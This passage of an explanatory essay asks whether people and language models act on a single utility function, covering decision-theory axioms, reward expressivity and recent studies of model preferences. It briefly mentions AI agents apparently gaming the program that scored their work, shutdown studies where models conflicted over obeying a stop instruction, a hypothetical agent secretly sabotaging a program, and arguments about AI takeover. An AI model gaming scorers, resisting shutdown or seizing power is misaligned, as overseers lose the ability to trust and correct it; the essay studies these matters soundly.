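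Violations of transitivity look more like mistakes, because few people would defend them once they noticed them. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of $5 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4, each with slightly better odds and a slightly smaller prize than the last. Some people preferred the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, because the odds looked nearly equal, but preferred the better odds when comparing the two ends. Someone with such preferences would pay a small fee for each of a series of swaps and end up with the gamble she started with.

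Continuity fails if a person considers an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is acceptable. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) work through this case in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*. Suppose a person prefers £20 to £10, and £10 to such a disaster. Continuity requires some gamble between £20 and the disaster to be exactly as good as £10. But any gamble that includes the disaster is worse than £10, and £20 for certain is better, so no such gamble exists. People sometimes speak of their children's safety in this way, but they also accept the small risk of driving their children to the cinema, which fits a very large but finite loss better than an infinite one.

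#### Options that resist comparison

Completeness may be the hardest axiom to defend as a description of people's considered aims. Bowling and colleagues distinguish being indifferent between two things from having no preference at all, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on virtues such as justice and mercy. The philosopher Joseph Raz discussed someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, who may judge that neither would be better for her. If she were simply indifferent, adding £1,000 a year to the lawyer's salary would make her prefer law, because the legal career would now be better than one she ranked equal to music. But she may still be unable to say that law is better.

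Raz concluded that such options are not comparable. Chang thinks they are comparable but "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equal. Either view is a problem for a single utility function, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. One could object that the woman does have a preference but does not know enough about the two careers to discover it. Nobody can rule this out in a particular case, but more information does not always make such choices easier.

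Economists have worked on utility theory without completeness since Robert Aumann's paper of 1962. In one approach, a person has several utility functions and prefers one option to another only if every function scores it higher. Suppose one of the woman's functions gives law 6 and music 5, while another gives law 4 and music 5. A pay rise worth half a point raises law's scores to 6.5 and 4.5, so the two functions still rank the options differently. If she eventually has to choose and enters law school, an observer will record a preference for law that she never had.

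### Preferences that reverse with time

The four axioms apply to preferences at a single moment, so a person can satisfy all of them every day and still reverse Monday's decision on Friday.

Consider a choice between 50 on day 10 and 100 on day 15. The person is a hyperbolic discounter, like Alice with her unwritten paper, and values a reward at

value = amount / (1 + delay in days).

The table compares her with someone who discounts *exponentially*, multiplying the value by 0.9 for each day of delay, as the standard model of an agent does:

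| Seen from | Hyperbolic: 50 | Hyperbolic: 100 | Exponential: 50 | Exponential: 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 4.5 | 6.3 | 17.4 | 20.6 |
| Day 6 | 10 | 10 | 32.8 | 38.7 |
| Day 10 | 50 | 16.7 | 50 | 59.0 |

The hyperbolic discounter plans to wait for the 100, is indifferent on day 6, and then takes the 50 when it arrives. The exponential discounter never changes her mind. If she multiplies by δ for each day of delay, the value of the 100 divided by the value of the 50 on any day t up to day 10 is

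100δ^(15 − t) / 50δ^(10 − t) = 2δ⁵.

The date cancels out, so she prefers the 100 on every day if δ is above about 0.87, and the 50 on every day if δ is below that. However impatient a person is, exponential discounting cannot make her reverse a preference just because time has passed.

#### A person as a series of bargainers

Ainslie's *Précis of Breakdown of Will* (2005) contrasts two accounts of temptation. In the conventional one, a governing faculty such as the ego values the future consistently, and an impulse disturbs it from outside. In Ainslie's, no faculty is in charge. His book *Breakdown of Will* (2001) presents people as more like populations of bargaining agents than like organisations with a chain of command. For example, a person's Monday self wants a later reward of 100, their Friday self wants an earlier reward of 50, and each has some power over the other.

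The earlier self can act first. It can put the money in an account that pays out only on day 15, or promise a friend to wait. It can also try to turn a single choice into a series. Suppose that the same choice will come round every ten days, five times in all, and that the person is deciding two days before the first 50 is due:

| What she is deciding | Value of taking the 50s | Value of waiting for the 100s |
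|---|---|---|
| This choice only | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| All five choices together | 25.4 | 26.3 |

If she considers this choice alone, she prefers the 50. If she thinks she will make the same choice on later occasions, she prefers to wait, because the later 100s are all far enough away to look better than the later 50s. Ainslie writes in *Recursive Self-Prediction* that people come to treat similar choices as moves in a game like a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each self would like to take its own 50 while all the others wait. But if it gives in, it has evidence that the others will too, and so loses its reason to wait. Treating a choice as a test case gives people extra motivation, which Ainslie thinks they experience as willpower.

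Taking the choices together is not always enough. On day 10, the five 50s are worth 59.8 in total and the five 100s only 31.7, so the person would need to have committed herself to the 100s beforehand.

If Ainslie is right, knowing what rewards a person faces is not enough to predict what she will do. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* concludes that a person who bargains with herself in this way has no unique preferences that one could predict from her earlier incentives. Two people may discount future rewards in the same way and face the same temptations, but the one who expects to keep her resolution has more reason to try than the one who expects to fail.

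A rival description gives the person one lasting objective and a biased planner. Steinhardt and Evans modelled Alice this way. Both descriptions can fit the same record of choices, but they differ on what would help her. If she gives a friend the money on day 0 to keep until day 15, and demands it back on day 10, the friend has to decide which request to honour. A friend who treats the reversal as a bias would honour the first request and keep the money until day 15.

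### Desires about desires

People also have views about their own motives. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt based a theory of free will on this fact in 1971. Sider defines its terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A *second-order volition* is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt used the word *wanton* for someone who does not care which desires move them.

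He compared three drug addicts, who would behave alike as long as the only choice was whether to take the drug:

| Addict | View of the craving | With the drug at hand | Offered a cure for the craving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | Wants it not to win | Takes it | Has a reason to accept |
| Willing | Is content to be moved by it | Takes it | Has a reason to refuse |
| Wanton | Has no view | Takes it | Follows whichever desire is strongest |

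A utility function that scores only taking the drug and abstaining would be the same for all three. Offering the cure gives the observer more evidence, because accepting or refusing it is a choice about which desires to have.

Critics of Frankfurt have asked why a desire about desires should have more authority than any other desire. The unwilling addict might also wish that she worried less about her cravings, which would be a third-order desire, and the series has no obvious end. This objection counts against the claim that the highest level is the person's true self, but people still have desires at several levels. A single objective is then harder to find, because no level is clearly the right one to maximise.

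The economist Amartya Sen made a related complaint about economics in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". In a passage quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), he wrote that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to describe her interests, her welfare, her view of what she should do and her actual choices. He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?"

Someone may choose to spend a free afternoon donating blood, and think it right, while believing that she would be better off at home. A single ranking cannot place donating both above and below staying at home. Sen proposed that people also have *meta-rankings*, or rankings of rankings. For example, a person who ranks steak above lentils may wish that she ranked lentils above steak. A utility function over dinners cannot represent that wish. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) formalises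 part of Sen's criticism and explores other versions of the revealed-preference axiom, the economists' rule for when choices are consistent.

### Whether a richer function absorbs these cases

Defenders of a single function can reply that all these examples describe outcomes too crudely. Winning nothing after turning down a certain million is worse than simply winning nothing, because it brings regret. If regret is part of the outcome, someone who chooses A and D violates no axiom. The function can also include the date, the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and the shame of giving in to a craving.

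This reply always succeeds with enough additions, which is its weakness. Suppose a person chooses between every pair of dishes from a menu of five. There are ten pairs, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns of choice. Only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 of them come from a fixed ranking without ties. The claim that she has such a ranking therefore excludes the other 904, and her choices could easily prove it wrong. With ten dishes, only about one pattern in ten million would fit. But if "fish when the alternative was steak" may count as a different outcome from "fish when the alternative was lentils", every pattern fits some function, and the claim that she maximises one excludes no pattern. This is the same triviality problem that made the broken robot a perfect maximiser of shuttling.

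A richer function still makes predictions if we can measure the added feature separately from the choices it is meant to explain. For example, in Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the value of water depends on the body's need for it, which an experimenter can control. Regret can also be tested. If it explains the choice of D over C, someone who is told in advance that the winning ticket will be announced should prefer C. If she chose D and ticket 1 came up, she would know that the other choice would have won her a million, just as she would with B. If she still chooses D, regret of this kind is not the explanation.

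Other cases are harder to fit into one function. More detail about outcomes does not help the woman choosing between law and music, because she cannot rank the two. A function can penalise the unwilling addict for giving in, but if she takes the drug anyway, it has to score taking it above abstaining even after the penalty. This leaves out the conflict she reports, that she acts on a desire she does not want to act on. An observer can represent that conflict only by attributing the failure to her planner, and then her choices no longer directly reveal her objective.

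A single function can therefore model well what someone will buy, drink or gamble on when the researcher decides beforehand what counts as an outcome. The claim that one function covers everything a person aims at is false if outcomes are described plainly, and if they can be described in any way at all, almost any behaviour would fit it.

### What a reward for each step can express

Even perfectly consistent preferences may not fit a reward function, which has to assign rewards step by step. Bowling and colleagues showed that a reward function can still represent them if it may depend on the agent's whole history, because the reward for each step can equal the amount that step adds to the utility of the history so far.

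For a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the present step, the four axioms are not enough. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences must also satisfy a fifth, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Take two possible futures and put the same step in front of both. The axiom requires the strength of the preference between them to be multiplied by some factor γ between 0 and 1, which may be different for different steps. Preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when the utility of a course of action has the form

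u(step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(future).

Adding the same step before both options can therefore weaken or remove a preference between them, but never reverse it. The hyperbolic discounter breaks this rule. She prefers 50 now to 100 in five days, but if both are delayed by ten days, she prefers the 100.

#### "Be consistent"

Abel and colleagues give another kind of goal that no Markov reward can express, which is for an agent in a grid to "always move in the same direction", whichever direction it chooses. The two-room robot is enough to prove this. Suppose its designer wants it to do the same thing in both rooms, so that "always stay" and "always move" are both optimal and the two mixed policies are not. As before, a policy is optimal if it takes a best action in every room.

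1. If "always stay" is optimal, staying is a best action in A and in B.
2. If "always move" is optimal, moving is a best action in A and in B.
3. Both actions are then best in both rooms, so the robot cannot go wrong. "Move in A, stay in B" is also optimal, and so is "stay in A, move in B".

For example, suppose the reward is 1 for staying in A, −8 for moving from A, 2 for staying in B and 11 for moving from B. With a discount factor of 0.9, "always stay" and "always move" both give a total discounted reward of 10 starting from A and 20 starting from B. The two inconsistent policies, which stay in one state and move from the other, give the same totals.

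The designer also cannot make one consistent policy slightly worse than the other while keeping both better than the mixed ones. If "always move" is not optimal, changing its action in one of the rooms must improve it, and that change produces a mixed policy.

The proof relies on the robot having to do well from both rooms. If it always starts in A, the designer can set a reward of 1 for every action except staying in B, which gets −100. "Move in A, stay in B" then scores very badly, while both consistent policies score 10. But "stay in A, move in B" also scores 10, because it never leaves A.

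In many human aims, the value of one decision depends on another, as with the worker's hammer and saw at the two benches. Parents, for example, may be happy to send both children to the local school, or both to a school across town, but not one to each.

The worker's remedy also works for the robot, which needs only a reward of 1 for repeating its last action. The impossibility proof therefore shows that the reward for such an aim must depend on more than the current room and action, not that parents who want to treat their children alike have more than one objective.

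Abel and colleagues also tested how often a goal cannot be expressed as a reward. They generated small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. In nearly all settings, some sets had no Markov reward that made exactly the acceptable policies optimal, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are not human aims, so these results are weak evidence about people, but they suggest that the problem is not confined to contrived examples. The paper also shows that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which is more relevant to people because they live in many environments.

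### Several numbers instead of one

Vamplew and colleagues argue that human and animal motivation requires a *vector* reward, a list of separate numbers that no single number could replace. Some of their evidence is biological. Eating salt, for example, affects taste receptors, signals from the gut and detectors that monitor the concentration of the blood. Pain calls for an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. Part of the brain's frontal lobe seems to compare different goods on something like a common scale, but their relative values change as an animal becomes hungry or thirsty.

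None of this rules out a single function, which can take an animal's needs into account, as Keramati and Gutkin's formula does. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* argues that goals with a limit built into them are different. Suppose that an animal wants as much food as possible while keeping its risk of being eaten at or below 1 per cent a day:

| What it does | Food per day | Risk per day |
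|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0% |
| Forages nearby | 4 | 1% |
| Forages far away | 10 | 2% |

Its best policy is to forage far away on a randomly chosen half of days, for an average of 5 units of food at an average risk of 1 per cent. No weighted sum of food and risk makes this the only best policy. If each percentage point of risk offsets less than 5 units of food, going far away every day is best. If it offsets more, staying at home is better than going far away. At exactly 5, the two score the same, and so does every mixture of them, including mixtures that exceed the limit.

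The goal also violates independence. Foraging nearby is better than foraging far away, because only the nearby trip is within the limit. But if each trip is mixed with an equal chance of staying at home, the nearby option gives 2 units of food on average and the far one gives 5. Both are now within the limit, so the preference reverses. Defenders of the axioms can say that this shows what is wrong with the goal, since it rules out a risk of 1.01 per cent however much food is available but gives no weight to a risk of 1 per cent. Real animals and people may have a smoother goal, for which a fixed limit is only a convenient summary.

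Strict priorities are the other main reason to use vectors. In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner proved that preferences that satisfy every axiom except continuity can still have utilities, but these may be lists of numbers, ordered the way a dictionary orders words. The second numbers matter only if the first are equal. Shakerinava and colleagues apply this to an agent that puts safety first. It takes the safer of two paths however much reward it gives up, and chooses by reward only when both are equally risky.

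It would be strange for a person to live this way. Almost any two options differ at least slightly in risk, so safety, as the first entry, would decide nearly everything, and the person would hardly ever go out for pleasure. A large but finite weight on safety describes most people better. Strict priorities may better describe some professional rules, such as a surgeon's refusal to operate without consent, although a rule about what someone may do is not obviously a preference about outcomes.

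Bowling and colleagues accept that vector rewards can express more than scalar ones, but point out that they do so only by violating at least one axiom. The disagreement therefore depends on whether aims must satisfy the axioms to be coherent. People do violate them, sometimes deliberately. A cycle of preferences looks like an error, but being unable to rank two careers may be a reasonable response to the options.

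A vector also cannot determine a choice until its entries are combined. Abel and Ho illustrate why they have to be combined before planning. A rat wants a large piece of cheese straight ahead, a small blue piece to the left and a small pink piece to the right. The best route to the large and blue pieces curves left, and the best route to the large and pink pieces curves right. Averaging the two routes takes the rat straight to the large piece, so it misses both small ones. Someone who wants to run a marathon and avoid injury faces the same problem. She needs to plan her training with both aims in mind, which requires some way of weighing them against each other, even if she could not state it and might weigh them differently next month.

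## Whether language models act on one objective

Researchers can test a language model much as they would a person, by offering it many pairs of outcomes and checking whether one utility function fits its choices. This test shows whether the model's stated preferences are consistent with one another, but not whether the model acts on them. The two questions have turned out to have quite different answers.

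### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed these in pairs to 23 models, asked which state each would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked about each pair ten times in each order, which gave a probability for each pair instead of a single choice.

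They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies at random around an average, following a bell curve. On this assumption, the chance that a model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is its spread, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If a horse has an average utility of 1 and a kayak 0, each with a spread of 1, the model should pick the horse 76 per cent of the time. The researchers found the averages and spreads that best fitted some of the choices, then checked how well they predicted the others.

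More capable models looked more coherent on four measures. They were more decisive, which the researchers treat as a sign of completeness. Their preferences among three outcomes were circular less often, and for the largest models less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected from tossing a coin for each pair. The fitted utilities predicted their other choices better. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as the expected utility theorem requires.

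Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense, and some of the values they report are alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers calculated such rates by fitting a curve of the form U = a × ln(number of lives) + b for each country. The result is very sensitive to a, which measures how strongly U depends on the number of lives. If a is 0.3 for both countries and b is 0.69 higher for Japan, the implied rate is ten to one. Yet if the spreads are 1, the model would favour Japan only 69 per cent of the time when the numbers were equal. A mild preference can therefore imply an extreme exchange rate when the number of lives has little effect on the model's choices.

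### Whether the preferences survive a different question

A model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot express indifference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the main findings of *Utility Engineering* did not replicate when a model could also choose indifference.

Mazeika and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that models already express indifference in forced choices when they pick the same letter in both orders. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a probability of 50 per cent for each option, and the fitted utilities then predict other choices much better.

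This supports the claim that GPT-4o had no preference at $3,000, but not that it valued the two options equally. If it had valued them equally, $3,100 should have been enough to settle the choice. If settling it took several thousand dollars more, the case would resemble that of the woman who could not rank law and music even after a pay rise, and a single utility function would not represent GPT-4o's preferences.

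Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the answer options or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the survey data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed when they translated their questions, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put pages of software logs before the questions. These results can both be right because Mazeika and colleagues measured correlations, and a correlation would stay perfect if a change of format raised every score by the same amount.

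#### Making an outcome slightly better

*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) gave newer models a more demanding test. The researchers took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and used seven versions of each, from much worse to much better. Someone who prefers a good generator to a bicycle should also prefer an excellent generator to the bicycle. The researchers compared every version with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, and counted how often a model's preference for an outcome stayed the same or rose with each improvement.

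Averaged over 16 models and settings, this happened in only 59.5 per cent of cases. The models knew which versions were better, since they picked the better of two versions 97.3 per cent of the time when they saw them side by side. More capable models were not reliably more consistent, as the results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 show:

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
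| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three, though it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent.

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. If the six steps between versions were independent, a score of 59.5 per cent would mean a model got about 92 per cent of them right. Ajayi and colleagues accept that some neighbouring versions may be too similar for a model to distinguish. But the test is too lenient in one respect, because a model passes if its preference never changes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1 per cent, but its choices responded to the improvements least often, so some of its consistency may come from not responding to them.

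These results are consistent with the claim that a utility function roughly fits the models' choices. Those choices mostly moved in the right direction, and knowing which version a model saw helped to predict choices not used in the fitting. But the results count against the claim that coherence increases steadily with scale, and against treating small differences in fitted utility as real preferences.

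Models are also inconsistent when they estimate what somebody else wants. Someone who would pay £30 for a kettle and £50 for a toaster should be willing to pay £20 to swap the kettle for the toaster. Ford, Bahk and colleagues asked models for judgements of this kind in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the answers. This matters for software that buys things for users, but it is not evidence about the models' own preferences.

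### Whether the preferences affect other behaviour

A person who would much rather fund one charity than another might work harder for the first. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for this effect in seven models. They first fitted utilities using Mazeika and colleagues' method, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. The outcome ranked either high or low in that model's preferences.

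Panels of three other models judged the work without knowing what the prompt had promised:

| What the researchers compared | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for more effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. Pleading with the models improved their work, so they could have done better. They also took into account what the sponsor would fund, since they wrote worse when the cause was harmful.

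The experiment does not rule out real preferences. A good surgeon may care more about some patients than others and operate equally carefully on all of them. The low-ranked outcomes were also often good in themselves, such as saving lives in a country the model ranked lower. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' preferences matched their advice about donations and what they refused to do, though the effects on their work were mixed or absent. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Fitted utilities therefore seem to predict what a model will say it favours much better than how hard it will work, whereas an agent with a single objective would have worked harder for the outcomes it preferred.

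### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Another approach starts from mistakes. If a model pursues a wrong goal, its mistakes should all tend the same way, and if it pursues nothing in particular, they should scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these two kinds of error. *Bias* is the distance between a system's average answer and the target, and *variance* is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Then

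error = bias² + variance, and error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose the right answer to a question is 1:

| The system's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 or 1 at random | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 nine times out of ten | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The last system is the most reliable of the three but has the highest error-incoherence. The measure therefore describes only the mistakes a system makes, not how erratic it is overall.

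The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real programming problems, and questions about AI safety. For the multiple-choice questions, they used a probability-based version of the formula, and other versions gave similar results.

Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, on every task and for every leading model. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question. Answers with longer than usual reasoning were about as accurate as the others, but their errors were less consistent. In one safety example, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and gave a different response in nearly every sample. Giving a model a larger reasoning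 budget usually reduced error-incoherence slightly, and averaging several answers reduced it a good deal.

As Qwen3 models grew larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed the same or rose, and that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias fell faster than variance as these networks grew, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

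Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This goes well beyond their measurements. All the models they tested date from 2025, and bias is defined only relative to a chosen target. An agent that secretly wants a program to fail might break a different part of it each time. Its test results would vary, so its error-incoherence would be high, although its aim never changed. Another agent might make the same arithmetic mistake every time and have an error-incoherence of zero without wanting anything.

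The attack on Hugging Face is evidence on the other side. The agents involved were newer than any in the study, and they seemed to focus mainly on the program that scored their work. *The Hot Mess of AI* allows for such cases. Its tasks had clear targets, and Hägele and colleagues expect consistent errors to dominate as models improve if the training objective is badly specified. If training had rewarded agents for satisfying a scorer by any means, one would expect them to focus on it persistently. But this is one incident, and it does not show whether the agents would have kept any such aim in a different task.

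### Language models compared with people

Present language models do not closely resemble either a single-objective maximiser or a person:

| | Single-objective maximiser | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between aims | The objective settles it | Common, and people may regret the result | Common when trained aims or instructions clash |
| Context | Changes the best action, not the objective | Cues trigger habits, and wording affects choices | A sentence in the prompt can change the preferences expressed |
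| Time | Keeps one objective | Memories and commitments persist, but plans may reverse | The network stays fixed after training, but usually starts each conversation afresh |
| Bodily needs | Matter only if the objective includes them | Change what food, drink and rest are worth | None |

The harmful causes in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment probably created a conflict between two trained aims, doing the task well and not contributing to harm. Some models refused to write anything, while others wrote less well. A person who disapproves of an employer may also work half-heartedly. The shutdown studies found similar conflicts between finishing a task and obeying an instruction to stop. Models seem to lack the unwilling addict's further wish to be moved by a different motive, or at least nobody has shown that they have it.

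Context affects models more deeply than it affects most people. Mazeika and colleagues told a model that it was each of several American politicians in turn, and fitted utilities to its choices. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. A human actor could do the same, but he can show his own preferences outside the role. It is disputed whether a model's usual assistant character is more than another role.

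The evidence about time is mixed too. GPT-4o-mini's utilities barely drifted as researchers added more text about software to the conversation. But when Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a larger sum after one to 60 months, the more capable models' choices fitted hyperbolic discounting better than exponential. The researchers take this to mean that the models give considerable weight to the future. It also makes them look less like the standard single-objective agent, which discounts exponentially. However, the models never had to wait for money, and they may have learned the pattern from human writing.

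Language models' lack of a body may matter most. A thirsty person keeps wanting water whatever anyone tells her, and innate drives like thirst seem to keep some human values stable. A model that says it would like a kayak has no use for one and is unaffected if it doesn't get one. Its preferences come from training and the prompt, so they may be less stable when either changes.

### How human-like the motives of a safe AI must be

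An AI with motives unlike ours may still be safe to use. Joe Carlsmith discusses this possibility in an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, in reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training will give AIs a complicated mix of strange drives, and that a powerful AI will take over the world to satisfy them.

Carlsmith thinks AI motives may well be strange, but less strange than the book suggests, because models learn human concepts such as honesty early in training. He also accepts that an AI optimising as hard as it could for slightly wrong values would probably leave the future almost worthless. But he thinks developers can aim for something easier, an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. Achieving that depends less on what the AI wants for the distant future than on which actions it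 rejects.

He compares two attitudes to lying. An agent that wants as few lies as possible would tell one lie today to prevent five tomorrow, but an agent that simply refuses to lie would not, even if the five later lies were its own. One fixed utility function over the whole course of events does not describe the second agent very well. An observer could assign it a function that penalises lying today, but tomorrow would have to replace that function with one that penalises lying on that day.

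Yudkowsky has argued that powerful agents will avoid such patterns because an agent without a consistent utility function can lose out through its own choices, as people with circular preferences can. Carlsmith replies that the theorems behind this argument don't involve time, so they do not obviously rule out a utility function that changes. An agent may also lose very little by being inconsistent. For example, someone who wants to succeed will usually gain more from a public speaking course than from making their preferences consistent.

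A harder problem is that an AI may obey a prohibition and still do what its makers feared. If it must earn as much money as possible without lying, it has a reason to look for harmful schemes that involve no lies. An AI with thoroughly human scruples would have the same reason, so making its motives more human would not solve the problem. More human motives might still help, because people can better predict how they will apply in new situations. Carlsmith thinks it may be possible to rely on alien motives in moderately capable systems, especially if developers also limit what the systems can do, but he considers this extremely dangerous in an AI that is smarter than people.

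On this view, an AI can be safe without having one objective, but only if it is consistent about what it refuses. The inconsistency that researchers have measured is therefore not reassuring in itself. A model that rejects a dangerous option 99.9 per cent of the time will still take it about ten times in 10,000 opportunities. Requiring three copies to agree before anything irreversible happens would reduce the chance of failure to roughly one in a billion per opportunity if the copies fail independently, but it would offer no protection if the failures come from a motive that all three share.
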